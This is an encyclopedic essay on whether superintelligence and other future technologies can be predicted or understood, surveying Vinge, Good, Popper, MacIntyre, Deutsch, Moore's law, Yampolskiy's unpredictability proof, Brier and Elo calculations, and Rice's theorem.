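# Forecasting Technologies That May Exceed Human Understanding

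## What it means to call a future technology unpredictable or incomprehensible

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines and methods people will build and what effects they will have. Governments, companies and researchers routinely do this for technologies such as batteries, vaccines and computers. Some writers hold that one kind of future technology cannot be forecast. Their usual example is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it "unknowable", say it is beyond human comprehension, or hold that nobody can predict what will happen after it arrives.

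Calling a future technology "unpredictable or incomprehensible" combines two claims. Predicting a technology means giving accurate probabilities for what it will do or what will follow from it, while understanding it means knowing how it works and why it behaves as it does. People often manage one without the other, so an argument that a technology can't be predicted may not show that it can't be understood.

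### What a forecast can state

A technology forecast may state whether something will exist, when it will arrive, how it will work, or what will follow from it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, makes all four kinds of statement. Vinge expected technology to create entities of greater than human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that "our models must be discarded" only when he discussed the consequences, and even there he expected progress to speed up enormously.

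So Vinge's claim of unknowability covers part of the fourth item and none of the other three. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do has not taken a position on whether or when somebody will build one. In a 1998 mailing-list post, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that Vinge's real disagreement with other people was over the second item. Hanson thought most people would grant that such changes are possible over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical step was to expect them within a few years.

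Armstrong and Sotala, who catalogued predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), sorted them by form. Some predictions give a date, while others are scenarios, such as the prediction that a human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy. Such a scenario is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given that another has happened. It lets a forecaster discuss what would follow from a technology without saying whether the technology will come. Armstrong and Sotala also kept a category for "issues and metastatements", which covers general problems with approaches to AI, up to and including impossibility. The claim that nobody can forecast superintelligence fits best in this category because it is a statement about forecasts.

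### How to score a forecast

"Unpredictable" has a definite meaning only if we can measure how good predictions are. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove her wrong, since she allowed for it. But we can judge her by her calibration over many forecasts, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the events to which she gave 0.8 will occur.

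The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is

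q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot control the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 0.9 on a quarter of mornings and 0.1 on the rest, and is right about those chances. She is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. The first forecaster used only a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies are used to estimate the chances in a new case, while the second also used information about the particular day.

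Technology forecasts are hard to score in this way. Scoring requires resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true, and "greater than human intelligence" is not yet such a rule. Scoring also requires many cases. Rain forecasts can be checked against hundreds of mornings, but superintelligence will arrive for the first time only once, if at all.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

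Histories of the idea usually begin with the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), recounts a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". The only record of the remark is Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, which describes an ending but does not mention prediction. An ending can be foreseeable. For example, a farmer who learns that a new dam will flood his valley can foresee the result, even though life there cannot continue as before.

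In the same obituary, Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". He added that after the war von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. Without stated probabilities and a full list of the guesses, nobody can tell how good a forecaster von Neumann was.

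In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition assumes people could understand its instructions. Good wrote that human intelligence "would be left far behind", but he did not infer that humans would be unable to foresee or understand anything after the explosion.

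Vinge made that inference in a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the text, preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and added that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He therefore linked the loss of understanding to the loss of extrapolation from the start, and he never quite separated them. The slides for a talk by Vinge (2005) describe what follows the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances.

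Vinge also read his own idea into von Neumann's earlier remark. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he took von Neumann to have meant that the situation would become unknowable, which is a stronger claim than the one in Ulam's sentence. He did acknowledge that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of something smarter than humans essential.

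### What the 1998 discussion separated

By the late 1990s the word "singularity" had enthusiasts and several meanings. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea more closely. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in the far future.

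In his comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create minds greater than human. Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity. Vinge appeared to hold all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether vertical progress and the arrival of superintelligence would count as a singularity if people had foreseen the results.

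Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two claims were true. He noted that it is a strong claim, because anyone convinced of it could not connect present actions to later consequences and so would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. A year earlier, in a post titled *Re: Black Goo*, he had proposed calling this sense "the horizon", partly so that people would stop using the word "singularity" as an excuse to close their minds. Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and defended a limited form of Unpredictability.

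Another commentator, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, passed on a different sorting by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found three meanings of the word:

- The *transcension* is a change in which people become something more than human and altogether unknowable.
- The *inflexion point* is the moment at which accelerating progress begins to slow.
- The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which present-day people can neither predict nor understand much of what happens.

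*models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) describes the inflexion point as a feature of logistic growth, which limits itself. A quantity x grows at the rate rx(1 − x/K), where r is its initial growth rate and K its ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where x reaches K/2, and slows after that. Anyone who knew r, K and the present value of x could calculate the date of this "singularity" and everything after it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews models ranging from rough sketches to detailed economic growth models, and reports that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Whatever the merits of those models, building one assumes that the approach to a singularity can be calculated.

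Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of the three meanings because people use it to end discussion, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. The prediction horizon is a more modest idea because it concerns what observers at a given date can see. Vinge accepted it as part of what he had meant. But its usual definition joins "predict" and "understand" with an "or", so it doesn't distinguish being unable to predict something from being unable to understand it.

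### Four senses of "unknowable"

Four narrower terms do the sorting.

| Term | What it asserts | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable in its actions | Nobody can say which particular steps a system or inventor will take | The next move of a much stronger chess player |
| Unpredictable in its outcomes | Nobody can assign informative probabilities even to the broad results | Which way a stone balanced on a ridge will fall |
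| Incomprehensible in practice | Humans do not understand it with the time, tools and explanations they now have | A proof too long for anyone to have read |
| Incomprehensible in principle | No human or group of humans could understand it, whatever time, tools and explanations they had | Algebra, for a goldfish |

The last row uses an animal as its example because nobody can give an example of something that humans can never grasp and then explain what it is. This is also one reason the claim is hard to assess. In the second row, "informative" means that the probabilities score better over many cases than reference-class frequencies alone or, where no such frequencies exist, than an even spread over the possibilities.

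Arguments for unknowability tend to establish one kind of unknowability and draw conclusions about another. Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge starts with the particular ideas that inventors will have, and extending it to broad outcomes takes further steps. Similarly, whatever is incomprehensible in principle is also incomprehensible in practice, but the reverse does not hold. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post of July 1998, illustrates this with an old computer chip trying to break codes that a far newer chip changes every day. By the time the old chip had worked out a code, the result would be obsolete, "but it would still be understanding".

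The same author noted that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, which is unsurprising. On this reading, Vinge was worried about a harder problem, that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. This is the severe form of unpredictability in outcomes, because a forecaster cannot put a probability on an event she cannot describe. A careful forecaster still reserves some probability for "something not on my list".

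Vinge responded to critics by separating a strong version of his claim from a mild one. The mild version is that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a difference of degree, and people might still come to understand a great deal of that progress. The strong version, that superhumans would be unknowable, is close to incomprehensibility in principle. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

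### Understanding without prediction, and prediction without understanding

Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but they cannot forecast next month's weather in detail because small errors grow. Suppose that an error in the measured state of the air doubles every two days. In thirty days it doubles fifteen times and grows about 33,000-fold. Instruments ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described the general case in the nineteenth century and called the places where it occurs "singular points". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces his examples, including a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a little spark that kindles a great forest. At such a point, an imperceptible difference can determine which of two valleys the rock falls into, so prediction is impossible even though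 rocks and fire are well understood. The broad result can sometimes be predicted even when the details cannot. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but they can say with great confidence that July there will be warmer than January.

People can also often predict the behaviour of things they don't understand. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a leading program will beat the local champion, and would score very well on a long series of such forecasts, without understanding any of the program's moves. One contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) suggested that humans might be to later intelligences as ants are to humans, and might still predict some of their behaviour, as ants predict some of ours. Bostrom similarly argued that if people knew a superintelligence aimed to fill the universe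 with pleasure, they could predict that it would gather matter and energy to do so, even if they had no idea what its extreme forms of bliss would feel like.

The chess spectator's only reason for confidence in the program is its record of past games, and Bostrom's forecaster can tell what the matter and energy are for only by knowing the goal. Forecasters of a first superintelligence would have no record of earlier ones, and its goals might be in doubt. The chess example therefore shows only that people can predict something they don't understand when they have other evidence to rely on.

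## The view that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The best-known argument that some forecasts are impossible comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and rests on the fact that people keep learning things. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its course. One of his main examples was Marxism, which held that capitalism must give way to socialism. If the argument works against Marxism, it seems to work against technology forecasting too, because new technology depends directly on new knowledge.

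### Popper's five steps

Popper wrote in the preface that his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and that he could now refute it on strictly logical grounds. Both naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, set out his refutation, which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
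2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism collapses, because it aims at such a science.

The first step is easy to accept. McDonough's example is the discovery of antibiotics, which changed history and which nobody could have foreseen. Popper supported the second step by observing that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. As naimisha_forest puts it, if anyone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

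McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who forecast that a growing population would outrun its resources, causing mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the knowledge of his day and could not account for what people would later learn about producing food and managing land.

Popper said that he had refuted the possibility of predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that most predictions in natural science have this conditional form, "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they know the laws of motion and the present state of the solar system, and because that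 system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper denied that success in predicting eclipses is a reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

Popper admitted that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof of the second step. He claimed to have a proof elsewhere, which he first presented in two 1950 papers on indeterminism in physics and later developed in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Takács, who has written on the same paradox, traces Popper's derivation to the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms and rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Popper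 expected many people to doubt the proof's significance because it was complicated and formal.

A simpler case, of a kind that philosophers discussed in the 1960s, shows the difficulty. Suppose that one machine must print 0 or 1 to predict which of the two numbers a second machine will display a minute later. The second machine reads the printout and always displays the other number. Whatever the first machine prints will therefore be wrong, and extra speed or memory would not help. A single machine that predicts its own display and then displays the other number will also always be wrong.

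Nothing in this example is random. Someone in another room who knows how both machines work can predict A perfectly, as long as she keeps her prediction from them. McDonough traces Popper's second step to his indeterminism, the belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. But the prediction in this example would fail even in a deterministic world, because it becomes one of the causes of the event.

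Popper extended the result from single predictors to whole societies, and societies react to predictions about themselves. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism, and change their practices to prevent it. Reactions can also make a prediction come true, as when depositors withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank will fail. In the machine example, this corresponds to a second machine that copies the printout, so that A = P and either prediction is correct.

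The proof therefore establishes less than Popper needed. It shows that no predictor embedded in the world can be right about everything, including its own future results, and a single unavoidable failure is enough to prove that. It doesn't establish how often a forecaster will be right about other questions, and technology forecasters don't need to be right about everything. It also doesn't rule out one person predicting what another will learn. A mathematics teacher can say in September which theorems her class will know by June. But the researchers who are furthest ahead have no such teacher, so Popper's informal remark still has force for discoveries that are new to everyone.

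### MacIntyre and the invention of the wheel

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a memorable version of the argument to challenge the authority of managers and other experts. He thought this authority rested on social science's claim to have found law-like generalisations that predict human behaviour, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains.

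MacIntyre imagined two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. To predict a radically new concept, a person must state it, and stating it for the first time is inventing it. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting radical conceptual innovation is "itself conceptually incoherent".

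The Theopolis Institute's *What Science Cannot Know* (2014) summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, that people cannot even ask about things for which they have no concepts. The ancient Romans, for example, had no concept of electronic computers, so they could not make predictions about them. The summary adds that present science cannot understand future science. This is true in the sense that a Roman engineer would have been baffled by a circuit diagram. But he might have been able to learn to read one, so the example shows at most that computers were incomprehensible to him in practice.

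MacIntyre's argument covers only radically new concepts, and much new technology doesn't depend on these. Ballor applies the argument to a speech in which Bill Gates forecast advances in speech recognition, handwriting recognition and touch screens. He finds that most of what Gates described falls outside the argument, because it combines and alters concepts that people already had. The argument also fails to distinguish having an idea from making it work. Physicists have been able to describe a fusion power station for decades, but someone who predicts the first commercially successful one still lacks the engineering knowledge to build it. Only Popper's version of the argument applies to that knowledge.

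MacIntyre also drew on a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church to argue that nobody can predict future proofs in mathematics. Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it has a proof. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every formula, so a mathematician may still have good reason to think somebody will soon prove a particular conjecture.

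MacIntyre was clearer about the relation between prediction and understanding than many who have used his argument. He insisted that an unpredictable event may still be explicable. He imagined computers that converse, pursue goals and make decisions. He thought engineers could explain every movement of such a machine in electrical terms, even though the machine itself could not predict radical new concepts or the outcome of decisions it had not yet made. Likewise, nobody could have predicted the wheel in MacIntyre's sense, but a child can understand one.

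### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's conclusion about future knowledge and uses it to distinguish prediction from prophecy. For Deutsch, a *prediction* follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. A *prophecy* claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. An astronomer who calculates how the Sun will change over the next five billion years is making a prediction. If she adds that the change will kill our descendants, that is a prophecy, because by then they may have learned how to prevent it or to live elsewhere.

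The distinction helps explain why Malthus's forecast was wrong. He could describe the problem of feeding more people, but not the solutions, because nobody had found them yet. A forecast that includes known problems but not unknown solutions will tend to be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because new knowledge creates dangers too, as it did with nuclear weapons.

But Deutsch's two categories leave out much ordinary forecasting. An insurer with no deep explanation of house fires can still set a sensible premium from past claims. Someone might estimate the success rate of research on a certain kind of problem in the same way. Deutsch would have to call that estimate prophecy because it depends on knowledge that researchers have yet to create, but it may still be well calibrated.

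### The objections

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* disputes the second step. It argues that Popper has merely defined future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that there will be any. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

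This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have used logic alone. It does less damage to his conclusion because, even according to the essay, unforeseen knowledge has been enormous in the past and probably will be in the future. But his argument does need the factual premise that people will keep making important discoveries that nobody foresaw. Popper thought this extremely likely because knowledge has influenced history so strongly up to now. He was in effect extending a past trend, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that trends cannot support predictions because they may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. It is hard to hold both views without accepting that a trend sometimes supports a probable forecast.

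A second objection concerns what a forecaster must describe, since a person can predict something under one description and not under another. MacIntyre's own example shows this. He imagined a chess player with an identical twin who always makes the same moves as he does in the same endgames. If the player learns that his brother faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but not that he will move the knight. MacIntyre used the example to defend his claim that people can't predict their own undecided choices.

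Likewise, people can predict a discovery by describing what it will do, without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. "A vaccine against this virus" and "a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram" also describe only what an invention would do. MacIntyre even listed, among the regularities that make social life predictable, that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He therefore accepted that people can forecast that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution.

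The third objection is to the step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history. Popper's first premise is that knowledge strongly influences history, not that it determines everything. Mises Wire argues that even if nobody can foresee all the important developments, somebody might foresee one of them, such as the end of capitalism. The essay leaves readers to work out Popper's reply, but McDonough's account suggests he would say that an unforeseen discovery might prevent any predicted development. That is true, but a forecast that gives probabilities already allows for the possibility of being wrong.

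A small calculation shows how much the possibility matters. Let u be the chance that an unforeseen discovery overturns a forecast's assumptions before the date in question. Let p be the chance of the event if no such discovery occurs, and r its chance if one does. The overall probability is then

(1 − u)p + ur.

Suppose the forecaster knows only that r lies between 0 and 1. The overall probability must then lie between (1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u. If p is 0.9 and the chance of an upsetting discovery over the next decade is 0.1, the range runs from 0.81 to 0.91, which is narrow enough to be useful. Over a century, with the same chance in each decade, u rises to about 0.65 and the range widens to between 0.31 and 0.97, which is too wide to be very informative.

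So the disagreement is about the size of u. Popper's argument shows that u is above zero for almost any forecast about society, and the calculation shows why it matters more over long periods, but neither gives its value. A forecaster has to estimate u from how often discoveries have made similar forecasts wrong, and may struggle to tell which forecasts are similar when the technology is unlike any earlier one.

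### Moore's forecast of 1965

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast in the magazine *Electronics*. It concerned the number of components on a chip at which each component cost the least. That number had roughly doubled every year since 1959, reaching about 60. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, and he concluded that it would be about 65,000 by 1975.

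Moore later counted about nine doublings in those ten years instead of the ten he had forecast, so he was too high by a factor of about two, for a quantity that had grown roughly five-hundredfold. Assuming the same *absolute* growth as in 1959–1965, about ten components a year, would have given a forecast of fewer than 200 components in 1975, too low by a factor of more than 150.

Moore did not know how manufacturers would do it. In the following years, engineers developed a way of making transistors that uses the silicon gate to mark out the neighbouring regions, so the parts line up automatically. They also invented a one-transistor memory cell and machines that project a circuit pattern onto the silicon without touching it. Moore's article described none of these. His forecast suggests that people can predict a level of capability without knowing the discoveries that will produce it.

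Popper's defenders have two good replies. The first is that Moore's trend was only a trend, and in 1975 Moore himself predicted that it would slow to a doubling about every two years by around 1980. The second is that a famous forecast can become a target. Chip makers later planned their work around the expected rate of improvement, which helped to make it happen. This second reply is weaker for the first decade, before the forecast was famous. Neither reply shows that the growth was unpredictable. Moore's success also cannot show how reliable such forecasts are in general, since people remember his article partly because it turned out well.

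### What remains unpredictable

None of the objections shows that anyone can predict the content of radical discoveries. Nobody today can state the central idea of a theory that somebody will first think of in 2060. In the previous section's terms, inventors' actions are unpredictable, at least when those actions consist of having new ideas. The Technium, a website about technology, gives atomic fission as an example: a scientist told in advance that two pieces of metal could release the energy of ten thousand tons of coal would have thought it impossible.

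Even if future knowledge cannot be predicted, forecasters can still assign probabilities to outcomes, such as a technology reaching a given level of performance or someone solving a problem that people can already describe. Over short periods, they can expect many things to continue much as before. Ballor also allows that radical innovations are statistically likely, even though nobody can say what they will be.

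Physical limits can also be forecast even if future knowledge cannot, and Popper's own account of science explains why. He regarded laws of nature as prohibitions, so he read the law of conservation of energy as ruling out perpetual motion machines. That is a forecast about every machine anyone will ever build. It could be wrong, since Popper thought any law might turn out to be false, but it doesn't depend on guessing what inventors will think of. Fission was consistent with the law because it drew on a store of energy that people had not known how to release.

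The argument implies that no one can describe in advance the new ideas a superintelligence would have. It implies the same about the new ideas of next century's human chemists, so it gives no special reason to think a superintelligence unpredictable. Treating superintelligence as a special case requires a further argument about what greater intelligence does.

The argument also creates a difficulty for people who say that humans will never understand such a system. As The Technium recounts, the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte decided that the stars could never be more than reference points in the sky. The spectroscope, which reveals what a star is made of from its light, proved him wrong, and within half a century of his death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics. Like Comte's claim, "Nobody will ever understand this" is a prediction about future knowledge. If Popper is right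 about such predictions, it needs a proof that understanding is impossible, not just a record of failure so far.

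## The view that greater intelligence closes off the future

Popper's argument applies to next century's human chemists as much as to a superintelligence, whereas Vinge's depends on the superintelligence being smarter than humans. Farming and the Industrial Revolution changed how people lived, but the people in charge afterwards were no cleverer than their predecessors, and forecasters could assume this. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) asked whether anyone now knew more about the world after the singularity. He thought not, because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us".

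### The wall across the future

Vinge (1993) began with a problem in his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, so he thought they were probably the first to feel the difficulty. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is thin evidence that the future can't be forecast, because a forecaster needs only a probability, not the motives and dialogue a novelist needs, and so may be able to see much further ahead.

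Vinge supported this view mainly by comparing people with animals. He liked to imagine bringing Mark Twain to the present in a time machine. Twain would catch up in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain the modern world to a goldfish. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared how events after the singularity would seem to us with how opera seems to a flatworm. He thought that earlier inventions had left people in Twain's position, lacking only information that somebody could give them, but that the singularity would leave them like the goldfish, unable to use that information.

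Faster thinking alone would not close off the future. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A forecaster can predict what the weak kind will do by assuming that it will do what people would have done, only sooner. Forecasters have no comparable model for the strong kind, which Vinge considered the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

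Hal Finney, whose post opens the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), replied that even ants predict some human behaviour. He argued that insects don't understand anything but have a built-in model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have done well by living alongside us. But Finney chose species that had prospered. The dodo evolved on an island without large predators, and its model of large animals worked until sailors arrived. It did not flee from them, and they helped to wipe it out.

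### Minds that copy, merge and redesign themselves

A forecaster can't learn from the goldfish comparison which of her assumptions will fail. Vinge was more specific about what superhuman minds might be like. He expected them to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and asked what would happen "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged". In a scenario he wrote in 1996 and attached to his 1998 replies, he described billions of connected nodes, many of them superhuman, with no fixed boundaries between them. A large mind might form to work on a very hard problem and later break up into smaller minds, some perhaps of human size. He took the idea partly from bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and partly from companies, which merge and split and often inherit the knowledge of failed rivals.

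Ordinary forecasts rely on assumptions about human minds. A demographer counts separate people and assumes that a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. An economist assumes that buyers and sellers have fairly stable wants, and a general who relies on deterrence assumes that his enemy has only one life. None of these assumptions would hold for a mind that could copy itself in an hour, merge with its rival or rewrite its own wants. This is the best part of Vinge's case, because it explains how forecasts would fail and does not depend on the analogy between goldfish and people.

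A forecaster who knows which assumption will fail can sometimes replace it. If a copy of a skilled worker costs no more than the hardware it runs on, an economist can infer that competition will push the price of that skill towards the cost of the hardware. Vinge himself made such a forecast when he wrote that competition would become less deadly because the losers would go on taking part. The assumption that wants are stable is much harder to replace. If a mind may come to want anything at all, a forecaster can infer little about its later behaviour from its present wants.

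The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a different objection with Vinge at a conference in 1982. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he thought someone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve", he said. Vinge accepted in 2008 that his claim might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way. The point beyond which the future can't be understood therefore depends on the observer, but people who have to make forecasts today are limited to their present intelligence.

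### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge argued from analogies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offered a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
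2. Then she can make the same decisions herself, by working out what it would do and doing that.
3. So she is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Chess illustrates the second step. Anyone who knew what the world champion would play in any position could play the same moves in a tournament and do as well as the champion.

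The word "always" matters because a person who predicts only half of a superintelligence's decisions can't match it by copying them. The third step follows only if she can predict essentially all of them. The proof therefore shows that she will get some decisions wrong, but not how many. She might know nothing about what the superintelligence will do, or she might predict most of its decisions correctly. For example, an amateur who can guess each of a champion's moves with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, will guess a whole game of forty moves correctly only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015).

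The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. If she had a copy of the system on a faster computer, she could run the copy first and see what it decides. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the person and the copy together are as intelligent as the system, so the proof still holds, but that wouldn't make her predictions any less accurate.

Yampolskiy conceded that his result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance, and he described the result as a limit on how accurate such prediction can be. So he proved that a superintelligence's actions would be unpredictable, but did not claim that the outcomes would be.

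### Vingean uncertainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who took part in the 1998 discussion, later used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for an observer's state of mind when she thinks about an agent more intelligent than herself. She becomes less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final result. In one of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn next, but he can predict that it will reach the airport.

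Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which estimates players' strength from their past results, a player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The formula makes the ratio of E to 1 − E ten times larger for every 400 points. A gap of 800 points, roughly that between a strong grandmaster and a good club player, gives E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If no games are drawn, E is also the chance of winning, and a spectator who uses it as her forecast can expect these Brier scores:

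| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Spectator's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The formula doesn't help the spectator predict any individual move. As the stronger player improves, the spectator will probably find the moves harder to guess, but her forecasts of the result will become almost perfect.

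These forecasts depend on knowing what the player wants. Suppose the spectator suspects that somebody has paid the grandmaster to lose. Let g be the chance that the grandmaster is trying to win, and assume that he will score about 0.99 if he is and about 0 if he isn't. His expected score is then about 0.99g. If g is 0.5, this is roughly 0.5, and the spectator can predict the result no better than if the players were equally strong. The grandmaster's skill helps the spectator predict the result only if he has some idea whether the grandmaster is trying to win or lose.

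### What undecidability adds

Some writers hope to get a stronger conclusion from computer science. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem, now called Rice's theorem, about properties of what programs output. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "yes". For any program P, someone could write a program Q that runs P without printing P's output, then prints "yes" once P finishes. Q prints "yes" exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on Q would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

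In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning of this kind to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program would harm people. The result is correct, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, since the program P can be a few lines of simple arithmetic. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that more intelligent programs are less predictable.

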